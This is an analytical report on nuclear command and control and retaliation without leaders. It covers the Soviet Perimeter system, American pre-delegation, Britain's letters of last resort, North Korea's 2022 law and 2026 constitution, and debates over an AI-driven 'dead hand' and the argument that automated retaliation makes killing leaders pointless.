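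Putting people in charge of the device did not satisfy Kahn either. No government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals the power to kill everyone on Earth. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender. An opponent might also find the device more provocative than an attack.

Kahn then considered using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would rush to publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. The bargain would fail as in Schelling's problem of the crossed letters, but here the failure would destroy the world.

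The magazine's editors explain that Kahn invented the device to attack the belief, common at the time, that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable. He did not intend it as a proposal, and he was more worried about a milder version, the "Homicide Pact Machine", in which a failure of deterrence automatically leads each country to destroy the other. This version has many of the same faults, but Kahn thought it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

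### Who is able to launch

Command systems consist of thousands of people as well as machines. Feaver, a political scientist, classified them by who holds the weapons and who can use them. Under assertive control, political leaders keep decisions at the centre and make it physically difficult for anyone else to launch, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles or fitting coded locks. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold usable weapons and have more freedom to decide. If lower commanders lose contact with the centre, an assertive system tends to fail safe, whereas a delegative one tends to fail deadly. Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so in his early-1990s article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver reasoned from general principles about which kind of control they would choose.

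Narang came to think that this division had held back the field, including Narang's own earlier work. Somebody other than the leader has to fire the weapons, so every state that intends to use them must hand over the ability to do so at some point, and the useful question is when. Ability is different from authority, since a crew with everything it needs to launch may still be under strict orders not to. Feaver and Giles David Arceneaux later adopted a similar scheme in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022).

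| Type of control | When crews become able to launch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | An accident or unauthorised launch at any time |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Preparations look like an attack, and officers gain control just as confusion grows |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, perhaps after nuclear use | An attacker cuts off the force before crews can launch |

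Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, considers assertive control the form with the least risk of escalation, but a state that adopts it runs a greater risk of being unable to retaliate. Conditional control can mislead outsiders. A state may look very cautious because it keeps its warheads in storage for years, and then within days give usable weapons to officers who have rarely handled them.

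According to Narang, states may delegate in peacetime for opposite reasons. A state may have great confidence in its safeguards and personnel, or its communications may be so poor that they might not survive the first shot. The first kind of state risks complacency. Narang calls the second "simply terrifying", though probably no state is in that position today.

### When the command system is the weakest part

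Blair, a scholar who had been a missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that strategists had spent too much time counting the missiles that would survive an attack and too little time on the far more fragile system that would have to order their use. If that system is likely to collapse, a state has to launch quickly, because if it waits out an attack it may be unable to launch at all.

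Suppose that 90 percent of a state's missiles would survive an attack, but the order to use them would get through only 5 percent of the time. No matter how angry the leader is, the chance of retaliation is at most 5 percent, which is below the 9 percent needed to deter the attacker in the two-move game. If the state instead plans to launch before the incoming warheads land, and an order given that early would get through 60 percent of the time, deterrence is restored without adding missiles. But the leader must then decide within minutes, from radar and satellite data, whether an attack is happening.

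The adversary will notice this change too. It has to worry that the state will launch because of a mistake, and if its own command system is also fragile, it has a reason to speed up its plans. Arceneaux, citing Blair, argues that such pressures can lead to nuclear use even if nobody intended it at the start of the crisis.

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, had seen part of the problem by 1958. He is best remembered for urging the United States to build forces that could survive a surprise attack. But in a passage that Narang and Sagan quote, he warned that greater alertness, dispersal and mobility would make unintended war more likely, though he thought this added risk would be smaller than the reduction in the risk of deliberate attack.

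### Why careful organisations still have accidents

Sagan doubted that better engineering and stricter procedures, the remedies most people would suggest, would be enough to deal with such dangers. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) drew on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody fully understands and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Other scholars were more hopeful. They pointed to organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and credited this record to strong leadership, training, backup systems and learning from mistakes.

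Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. This history seemed to favour the optimists, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or detonation. The records contained many more close calls than Sagan had expected. Sagan also found that people had reasons not to learn from them, because officers who report mistakes may damage their careers, and commands that admit mistakes may lose money or independence.

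Backup systems can create new risks. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four thermonuclear bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base and caused a nuclear explosion, it would have looked very much like the attack the crew was there to watch for.

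Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, is far less worried about inadvertent escalation to war. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), he concludes that it has almost never happened, especially since 1945, and that crises carry only trivial risks of it. He has a fair point against those who treat each close call as a narrow escape from war, since something usually stopped the incident from escalating. But there have been too few nuclear crises to rule out a risk of a few percent in each.

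### Different postures deter different attacks

So far in this report, deterrence has meant preventing a nuclear attack, but many states with nuclear weapons are at least as worried about a conventional attack. Narang argues that simply owning nuclear weapons does not deter both, and sorts the strategies of smaller nuclear powers into three kinds.

With a catalytic strategy, a state uses its weapons to bring in a powerful friend. South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb if it was losing a war, hoping the United States would intervene. This strategy needs only a handful of weapons, and the armed forces may never control one. With assured retaliation, a state promises to reply to a nuclear attack, as China does. Because it can wait to retaliate, it can keep tight control of its weapons, provided that its command system would still work after a nuclear attack. With asymmetric escalation,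 a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first to stop a conventional invasion, as Pakistan does against India. Officers must be able to use the weapons on the battlefield even if they lose contact with the capital, so they need control of them early.

The two-move game helps explain why the third strategy requires so much delegation. Suppose the defender's payoff is −30 if it gives way to a limited invasion and −110 if it uses nuclear weapons. Using them would leave it 80 worse off than giving way, compared with 10 worse off after a nuclear attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a border province is therefore much harder to believe, and a leader has more need to give others partial control of the decision.

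In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), Narang compared the conflicts of regional nuclear powers and found that asymmetric escalation did the most to deter conventional attack, while the other two strategies did surprisingly little. There are very few such states, so one or two can have a large effect on the result. They also chose their strategies partly because of the enemies they faced. The finding is still a problem for the view that a few survivable weapons are enough for every purpose. If Narang is right, the arrangements that best deter conventional attack are also among those that Arceneaux considers most likely to cause unintended nuclear use.

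### Why institutions alone do not bring stability

Commitment theorists value a response that nobody can stop, because an attacker has to take it seriously. Blair and Sagan fear that nobody could stop it if the apparent attack turned out to be a fault in the system.

Let *p* be the probability of retaliation after a real attack, and *e* the probability that the defender launches by mistake in a given crisis. With the payoffs used before, attacking is worth 10 − 110*p* to the adversary and waiting is worth −100*e*. Deterrence holds as long as

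*p* > (10 + 100*e*) / 110.

Suppose a state makes its response more automatic, which raises *p* from 50 to 95 percent and *e* from 1 to 5 percent. The threshold rises from 10 percent to about 14, but *p* is far above it in both cases, so the extra certainty achieves nothing in this model. Meanwhile, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in ten crises rises from about 10 percent to about 40.

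For the state with the fragile command system, whose *p* was at most 5 percent, the same increase in *e* might be necessary to get *p* above the threshold at all. Whether more commitment brings more stability therefore depends on where a state starts, and the fact that institutions matter doesn't imply that deterrence will hold.

The states with the strongest reason to accept this bargain may be the least able to carry it out safely. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that governments are more likely to adopt risky automation when they fear losing their ability to strike back. Narang and Sagan observe that some newer nuclear powers have less money, less experienced organisations and less stable politics than the Cold War superpowers had.

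### People build the institutions

A defender of the leader-centric view can object that leaders choose these arrangements, decide whether to switch them on and can usually change them, and that the officers who operate them may disobey. If so, the leader's psychology still matters, but at the earlier point when these choices are made.

Reiter goes further and argues that leaders rarely tie their hands over war, and that when they do, they tie them as loosely as they can. They fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they write loopholes into alliance treaties and avoid giving up control of escalation. In a later chapter of the same book, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter maintains that no state, including the Soviet Union with Perimeter, has given a computer the power to start a war on its own.

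North Korea shows how much the choice of command arrangements can depend on one leader. Smith and Bernstein (2022), in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, compare several ways Kim Jong Un could arrange for nuclear retaliation if he were killed. Naming a successor would create a rival, who might also choose to survive by not retaliating. Giving officers advance authority would mean trusting the military, and Kim has replaced its senior commanders unusually often. Kim could prepare an order to send out if an attack seemed imminent, which would keep all the power in his hands but would fail if the attack came as a surprise. Smith and Bernstein expect that Kim might switch between these arrangements as threats at home and abroad change. An enemy trying to predict the response would therefore have to know which threats worried him most at the time.

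Defenders of the institutional view reply that leaders cannot rebuild a command system in the middle of a crisis. Smith and Bernstein themselves say that a successor needs a separate command post, knowledge of the weapons and subordinates who already know when to obey. If Kim named a successor on the night of the attack, the missile crews might reasonably suspect that the new leader's orders were a trick. Earlier decisions also limit later ones. Narang notes that a leader with weak communications may have little choice but to hand over control once a war begins.

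Retaliation also does not have to be certain to deter. Leaders who tie their hands loosely, as Reiter describes, may still leave enough doubt to prevent an attack. The chance that crews will disobey also helps an attacker less than one might expect. Suppose ten missile crews survive, each able to launch without the others, and each has only a 20 percent chance of obeying an order to launch. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Their decisions may well be linked, however, because they have the same training and hear the same rumours. By the same calculation, if each crew had a 2 percent chance of launching without orders during a crisis, the chance of at least one unauthorised launch would be about 18 percent.

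## How states have planned to retaliate without their leaders

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and North Korea have made plans to retaliate if their leaders are dead or out of reach. Governments keep most of the details secret, so the evidence is uneven. Retired Soviet officials have contradicted one another in interviews. The American records are better, but the most revealing ones are more than fifty years old. British officials have described the procedure while keeping each prime minister's decision secret. North Korea has published a law, but outsiders can only guess how its officers would carry it out.

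### Perimeter

Soviet fears of a decapitation strike grew when American submarine missiles became accurate enough to threaten command posts. The Soviet Union could expect about half an hour's warning of missiles launched from the United States, but perhaps only a few minutes' warning of missiles from a submarine near its coast. In response, it built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, as a backup system for sending launch orders to its missiles after an attack had wrecked the normal command system. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

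Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, later explained how it worked. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives the same series of checks:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors that measure ground shocks, radiation and air pressure look for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
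3. If they find such signs, the system tests whether it still has a link to the war room of the General Staff. If it has, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
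5. If the people in the bunker decide to retaliate, they launch command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders as they fly.

Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says that three officers were on duty in the bunker and that the missile silos would open even if their crews were dead. Bruce Blair also thought that many Russian missiles could be fired by remote signal. If so, the duty officers may have been the last people able to stop those missiles. If all three had to agree, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of retaliation would have been 0.8³, or about 51 percent. That is far above the 9 percent that deterred the attacker in the two-move game.

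Requiring signs of an explosion as well as a dead link gives some protection against faults. If a crisis carried a 1 percent chance of a false sensor reading and an independent 1 percent chance of a broken link, both would happen once in 10,000 crises. But one event could meet both conditions. A Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near the General Staff would have set off the sensors and cut the cables.

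### Did Perimeter need the officers?

Some accounts describe a machine that launches missiles without any officers involved. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all the missiles automatically if its sensors detected the right combination of light, radioactivity and pressure. Vitaly Katayev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the system was working by the early 1980s but that somebody had to activate it by hand in a crisis.

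General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said engineers had designed such a system but the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov's account conflicts with Korobushin's own claim that the automatic system existed.

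Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They reported that several interviewees believed the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger, but only for use in crises. The study's analysts warned that people forget over time and remember selectively.

The best evidence indicates that people would have made the final decision. Yarynich, who had worked on the system, explained what happened at each stage, whereas Korobushin did not explain how the system would know that the leaders were dead. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, also concluded that officers in the bunker would have had to choose, and that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and thought it crazy. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces,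 also believes that a launch requires human action. Blair described an automated system in 1993 but by 2007 called it "semi-automatic."

Some of the disagreement may be over what "automatic" means. The sensors worked without human help, and so did much of the equipment that passed a launch order to the silos. Someone who had worked on those parts could honestly call the system automatic, even if three officers sat between the sensors and that equipment. None of this evidence establishes how Russia has set up the system since.

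### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, and most people in the West first heard of it from Blair in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. This looks like the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack but has not yet told anyone about it when the attack begins.

According to Yarynich, a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that if the warning was true, retaliation would follow even if everyone in the Kremlin died. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, a Russian writer on rocketry, said Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", meaning those on the Soviet side.

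Suppose the fragile command system in the previous section, whose order to retaliate had a 5 percent chance of getting through after an attack, gains a secret backup that raises the chance to 50 percent. The leader is then under less pressure to launch quickly, so a mistaken launch is less likely. But an enemy that doesn't know about the backup still estimates the chance at 5 percent and still has a reason to attack. Secrecy therefore kept Perimeter from deterring an attack, though the system could still make it easier for Soviet leaders to wait.

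It is hard to know whether Soviet leaders would have waited. They also kept the ability to launch on warning, and switching on Perimeter in a crisis might have made them bolder.

Russia has since been more open about Perimeter, which the Soviet Union had hidden from the United States. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was operational. In the summer of 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand on social media during a quarrel with Donald Trump, who said on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

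### American commanders with advance permission

President Eisenhower dealt with the danger of decapitation by authorising senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without him. In 1956 he approved their use for air defence, which made some sense when bombers might be minutes from an American city. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation. Officials took more than two years to work out the details, and commanders received the main instructions in December 1959. The government declassified much of this material only around the turn of the century, after requests from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

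Eisenhower's instructions allowed a commander under attack to order nuclear retaliation when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a lawful successor. Eisenhower had set the conditions in advance, but the commander decided whether they had been met and whether to retaliate. Crews would carry out the order as they would one from the president, although either they or the commander could still refuse.

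The permission covered some attacks on American forces overseas as well as the destruction of Washington, and a failed telephone line could leave a commander unable to reach a president who was unharmed. Ten days after John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if communications failed.

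Kennedy nevertheless left the arrangement in place, and President Lyndon Johnson approved revised instructions in March 1964. Later that year Johnson ran for election against Barry Goldwater, who wanted NATO's commander to have more authority over battlefield nuclear weapons. Johnson's campaign portrayed Goldwater as reckless, and voters could not have known that senior commanders already had conditional authority to use nuclear weapons.

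Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe instructions, code-named Furtherance, for commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions applied regardless of which country had attacked, whether the attack was nuclear, or even whether it was deliberate. President Johnson's advisers told him this was dangerous, and he approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

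Until then, the United States could have destroyed China in response to an accidental Soviet attack. Including China had almost no deterrent value, because China could not have prevented a Soviet attack and did not know it would be punished for one. The case also shows how a plan can become more dangerous than anyone intended when nobody has to defend it in public. Much less is known about later presidents' instructions.

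A commander with the authority to retaliate still needed a way to reach the missile crews. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air, code-named Looking Glass, with a general on board who could take charge of the bombers and missiles if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. The Emergency Rocket Communications System was another way to send the order. It began in 1963 with small rockets in Nebraska and moved a few years later to Minuteman missiles in Missouri, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record a launch order and fire the missile, which would broadcast the recording to forces below for up to about half an hour. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

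It resembled Perimeter's command missiles, but it had no sensors to detect explosions and no rule for deciding that the president was dead. Its rockets replaced broken radio links. Somebody with authority still had to supply the message, and bomber crews and missile officers had to check that the order was genuine and then act on it.

### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister has to write identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, explaining what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter goes into a safe inside another safe on board. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters without opening them.

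The letter is only for use if other arrangements fail. A prime minister can also name deputies who, if they survive, could order retaliation. If a submarine on patrol loses contact with Britain, its commander makes a series of secret checks to find out whether the country still has a government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. If the checks suggest that Britain has been destroyed, the commander opens the letter.

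The prime minister is said to have four main options: order the commander to retaliate, order the commander not to, leave the decision to the commander, or tell the commander to join an ally's navy, such as the American or Australian one. Retaliation would need the cooperation of several people on board. British submarines do not need a code from outside to fire their missiles, so a crew could still retaliate if nobody were left to send one. However, this also means that only discipline and procedure prevent a crew from launching without authorization.

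Britain once relied on pre-delegation instead. In the early 1960s, when bombers carried its nuclear weapons, the head of Bomber Command had authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and the prime minister could not be reached. Under the system of letters, a prime minister who writes a clear order makes the decision in peacetime, years before any attack, rather than leaving it to a commander during one.

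In the psychological case for deterrence, Pauly and McDermott expect survivors to retaliate out of anger, but the prime minister writes the letter before any attack, with nothing yet to be angry about. The prime minister therefore chooses between −100 and −110 almost as calmly as backward induction assumes. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if it had become necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said in 2015 that he would not use them. Anger might still affect the decision if the letter leaves it to the commander, whose family may have just died.

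The letter is like Schelling's messenger with fixed instructions, except that almost nobody knows what Britain's instructions are, so an attacker has to guess. Suppose it thinks that a third of prime ministers would order retaliation, a third would forbid it and a third would leave the choice to a commander who would fire half the time. The chance of retaliation is then 50 percent, or 45 percent if the submarine has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Even if only one prime minister in eight would order retaliation and the rest would forbid it, the chance would be about 11 percent with the same odds of survival, still above the 9 percent threshold.

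Public statements can change an attacker's guess about what the letters say. In 2016 an MP asked Theresa May whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she said yes. Her answer was useful as deterrence whatever she had written in her letters. But an attacker could not learn much from it, because a prime minister who had ordered restraint would have had every reason to give the same answer.

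### North Korea's law of 2022

South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korea's leaders in a war, and North Korea has responded openly. In September 2022, its parliament passed a law that kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with Kim Jong Un. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reported that the law also provided, for the first time, that if an enemy attack endangered the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately".

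Under the published text, Kim and a state nuclear command organisation, whose members he appoints, agree on a plan in advance. If an attack endangers the command system, the nuclear forces strike according to that plan. The law leaves open who confirms that the danger is real, how the order reaches the missile units, and whether those units need a code.

The North Korean law sets a much looser trigger than Perimeter's. The Soviet system checked for nuclear explosions and a lost link to the General Staff. The North Korean law, as written, could apply even if Kim were alive and the attack were conventional, so a missile that hit a communications centre might qualify. This may deter small attacks on the command system, but it also leaves more room for a mistake, especially since North Korea has poor early-warning equipment.

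38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a commentary published soon after the law, interpreted "automatically" to mean that surviving officials, rather than a machine, would send a prepared order without reconsidering it. Under the law, the command organisation assists Kim from the decision to its execution. The commentary found no sign that Kim intended to pass his authority to a successor.

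Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, also thought that calling the clause delegation or pre-delegation might go too far. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, he compared the clause to Perimeter, which he described as launching by itself once the leadership had been attacked. He expected North Korea to try to build a similar system in the long run if it had the technology. But if Perimeter relied on duty officers, the comparison makes a human role in North Korea more likely.

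Lee is right that the clause differs from what Eisenhower did. American commanders had permission to retaliate and could decide not to, whereas a North Korean officer following the 2022 law would be carrying out a decision Kim had already made. In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to decide whether the command system is in danger, and an officer who did not want to start a nuclear war could decide that it was not.

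### What the 2026 constitution adds

In May 2026 news reports announced that North Korea had changed its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if Kim was killed. The words they quoted, "automatically and immediately", came from Article 3 of the country's nuclear policy law, and North Korea had adopted them more than three years earlier. Fox News attributed them to what it called an updated provision. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* also reported a constitutional change, but correctly attributed the quotation to Article 3. The story seemed topical because Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had been killed earlier in the year.

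North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. South Korea's government released a version of the new text in early May, and North Korea put the full text online in November, as Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. The versions differ slightly in passages about the cabinet and the courts, but the South Korean broadcaster SBS found the same nuclear provision in both, in its report on the November text, *북, 선전매체에 헌법 전문 공개…'두 국가' 반영 공식화*.

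That provision is Article 89, which the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints in translation beside the old Article 103. Under Article 103, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds, commanded all the armed forces. Article 89 keeps this and adds that the chairman commands the nuclear forces specifically and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation.

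Article 89 does not provide for an automatic strike, and it does not mention Kim's death or an attack on the command system. Parliament had already added nuclear weapons policy to the constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023).

The word "may" means that Kim can delegate but does not have to. The Institute for the Study of War writes at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, but its own translation has "may", and so does a report on the November text by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026).

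Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changes. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges it highly probable that the article changes nothing in practice and only makes public, in broad terms, plans that North Korea has had for years. The Institute for the Study of War considers it North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University quoted in Kwon's *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (2026), thinks Article 89 could allow an automatic nuclear response even if Kim cannot make a decision.

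In 2022 the command organisation's role was to assist Kim, but the new wording lets him authorise it to use the weapons. Park's reading is possible, but it requires combining Article 89 with the older law or with orders that no outsider has seen. If Kim has already delegated his authority, subject to conditions, North Korea does have pre-delegation, and Lee's objection applies only to the 2022 clause. If he intends to wait for a crisis, a surprise attack could kill him before he delegates anything, and retaliation would depend on the prepared order. He seems to have little trust in his commanders, so he is unlikely to have given them this power in peacetime.

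An enemy has to consider both possibilities, which may suit Kim. The enemy also has to consider whether the officers would obey. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea quoted by Financial Express, thinks they probably would, because they would see any foreign attack as a threat to their own survival. The 38 North commentary on the 2022 law questioned whether the system would work at all under the stress of war. If Kim shares that doubt, he has a reason to use his weapons early rather than rely on the system.

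### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who decides, and when | What triggers action | Can a person still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | An official switches it on in a crisis; duty officers probably decide after the attack | Signs of a nuclear explosion and a dead link to the General Staff | Probably, until the officers launch the command missiles |
| American pre-delegation, as of 1959 | The president sets conditions in advance; a senior commander decides during the attack | An attack, with no time or means to get a decision from the president | Yes, both the commander and the crews |
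| British letters of last resort | The prime minister, on taking office; the submarine's commander, if the letter says so | Loss of contact with Britain, followed by secret checks | Yes, the commander and others on board |
| North Korea's law and constitution | Kim, in a plan made beforehand; the command organisation, if he has delegated authority to it | Under the 2022 law, an attack that puts the command system in danger | Unclear; the law leaves no room for refusal, but people probably pass on and carry out the order |

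Most of these arrangements rely on other people to retaliate if the leader is dead: an American general, a British submarine commander or, probably, three officers in a Soviet bunker. North Korea may rely on officers too, though outsiders know least about its system. An attacker who kills the leader therefore still has to worry about how other people will react, and it may not know their names or opinions.

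There is no public evidence that any of the four uses machine learning to decide on a launch. Perimeter's checks were fixed rules about sensor readings and communication links, and the American and British arrangements are essentially written instructions. Kim told a party congress in 2026 to develop AI for national defence, but nothing published connects that order to launch decisions. Some American writers have proposed a system that would learn from data when to retaliate, which would be new.

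## The argument that automated retaliation makes killing leaders pointless

Two of those American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wanted to automate retaliation because they feared that a president would soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Shaoyuan Wu's working paper argues more broadly that if retaliation no longer depends on leaders, an attacker gains nothing by killing them and has much less reason to strike first.

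### An American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) starts from the fact that warning time has shrunk. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, flying at around five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Radar might not detect a stealthy cruise missile at all, and an enemy could use such missiles to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

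Lowther and McGiffin considered three options that did not involve AI. The United States could make its forces harder to destroy, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, hoping the rivals would feel equally exposed and agree to negotiate. All three had drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth. The president would approve a set of responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose a response from the set and order it. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response".

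They were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They admitted that AI often fails, and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as one had learned the board game Go. They also said their main concern was not which option the United States chose.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that warning time was not really shrinking. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle, the Avangard, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time, though less idea of where it would land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but they already were during the Cold War. O'Brien did not separately address the hypersonic cruise missile behind the six-minute figure. Still, having only six minutes matters most to a state that has to launch before the enemy's warheads land,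 and the United States has submarines at sea that can launch afterwards.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the data. An adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to destroy the sensors once it starts. A program that plays Go always has the exact position of every piece, but a launch system would have to work with incomplete and possibly false data. If designers made the system cautious enough to ignore strange or missing data, it might do no better than the people it replaced. O'Brien preferred cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort.

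The Pentagon was not interested either. That September, Jack Shanahan, the general who ran its AI centre, responded to the idea with "No. We do not", according to Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) urged the United States to promise explicitly never to build a dead hand. They also urged it to answer new weapons by strengthening its second strike, which was close to the first option that Lowther and McGiffin had listed.

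### Wu's argument

Wu's argument does not depend on warning time. Wu describes it as structural rather than empirical, meaning that it identifies something on which the case for striking first depends and does not test it against history. It runs as follows:

1. Striking first is rational only if it lowers the probability, scale or certainty of retaliation. Otherwise it only settles which side suffers first.
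2. In the short time available, an attack can do this only by disrupting a human decision to retaliate. The leaders are a bottleneck through which that decision must pass, so the rest of the attack pays off only if it disrupts them.
3. A state can remove the bottleneck by authorising retaliation in advance and giving the job of carrying it out to a system that works without the leaders.
4. Killing the leaders then makes no meaningful difference to retaliation.
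5. Striking first therefore no longer lowers the attacker's risk, and stability comes from the design of institutions before a crisis rather than from restraint during one.

The first three steps are premises, and Wu infers the last two from them. Wu calls the condition in step 4 "decapitation irrelevance."

The second premise is the least obvious. Wu accepts that a first strike would also hit missiles, power stations, communications and railways, but argues that this damage helps the attacker only by influencing whoever decides whether to retaliate. Bombing power stations, for example, is supposed to make the public press its leaders to stop. If the leaders have already handed retaliation over to an automated system, public pressure cannot prevent it.

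Decapitation irrelevance does not require a perfect machine. Suppose an attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 60 percent if the leader lives and 5 percent if the leader dies. In the two-move game, an attack is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 9 percent, so killing the leader makes an attack worthwhile. If delegated execution raises the 5 percent to 55, killing the leader lowers the chance only slightly and leaves it well above the threshold. For Wu, killing the leader matters only if the attacker expects it to lower the chance of retaliation enough to make striking first rational again.

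An attacker might target the retaliation system instead of the leaders. Wu concedes that this could work in principle, but replies that the attacker would have to believe it had worked. Such a system has spare parts and routes spread over many places, and nobody can easily confirm that all of them have failed. An attacker used to be able to offset this uncertainty by killing the leaders and hoping that any surviving forces would hesitate. Automation removes that hope, so the attacker has to destroy nearly everything and know that it has done so. This is the best part of the paper, but it is better at explaining why there would be some retaliation than how much there would be, since a state that destroys half of its enemy's missiles will face fewer of them even if a machine launches the rest.

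Wu limits the argument in four ways. The defender must be able to retaliate on a scale that matters to the attacker. It must also be able to commit itself in advance, which excludes a state whose leader insists on approving every launch personally. The attacker must be unable to verify that it has destroyed every means of retaliation. Finally, the argument concerns only whether striking first reduces the risk of retaliation, so it does not imply that war is impossible and is not a guide to building such a system. Wu also thinks it applies best when an attack seems imminent, and less well when a state fears a rival's growing power and starts a war years before the expected threat.

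### Can a machine carry out a decision without making one?

Wu argues that leaders, not machines, still decide on war under automated retaliation. They decide beforehand, when they set the rules and thresholds, and the machine only carries out the decision if the conditions are met. Wu describes a range of human involvement. At one end, people keep a continuous veto and must confirm a launch in almost any circumstances. In between are systems that take over only in extreme conditions, such as a complete loss of communications. At the other end, the system launches once events cross a threshold, whatever the leaders do.

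Wu says the argument applies wherever in this range a state chooses to be. But the argument fails at the veto end, because killing the people who must confirm a launch would prevent the launch. Wu's conclusion therefore holds only for systems that can launch when those people are dead or out of reach.

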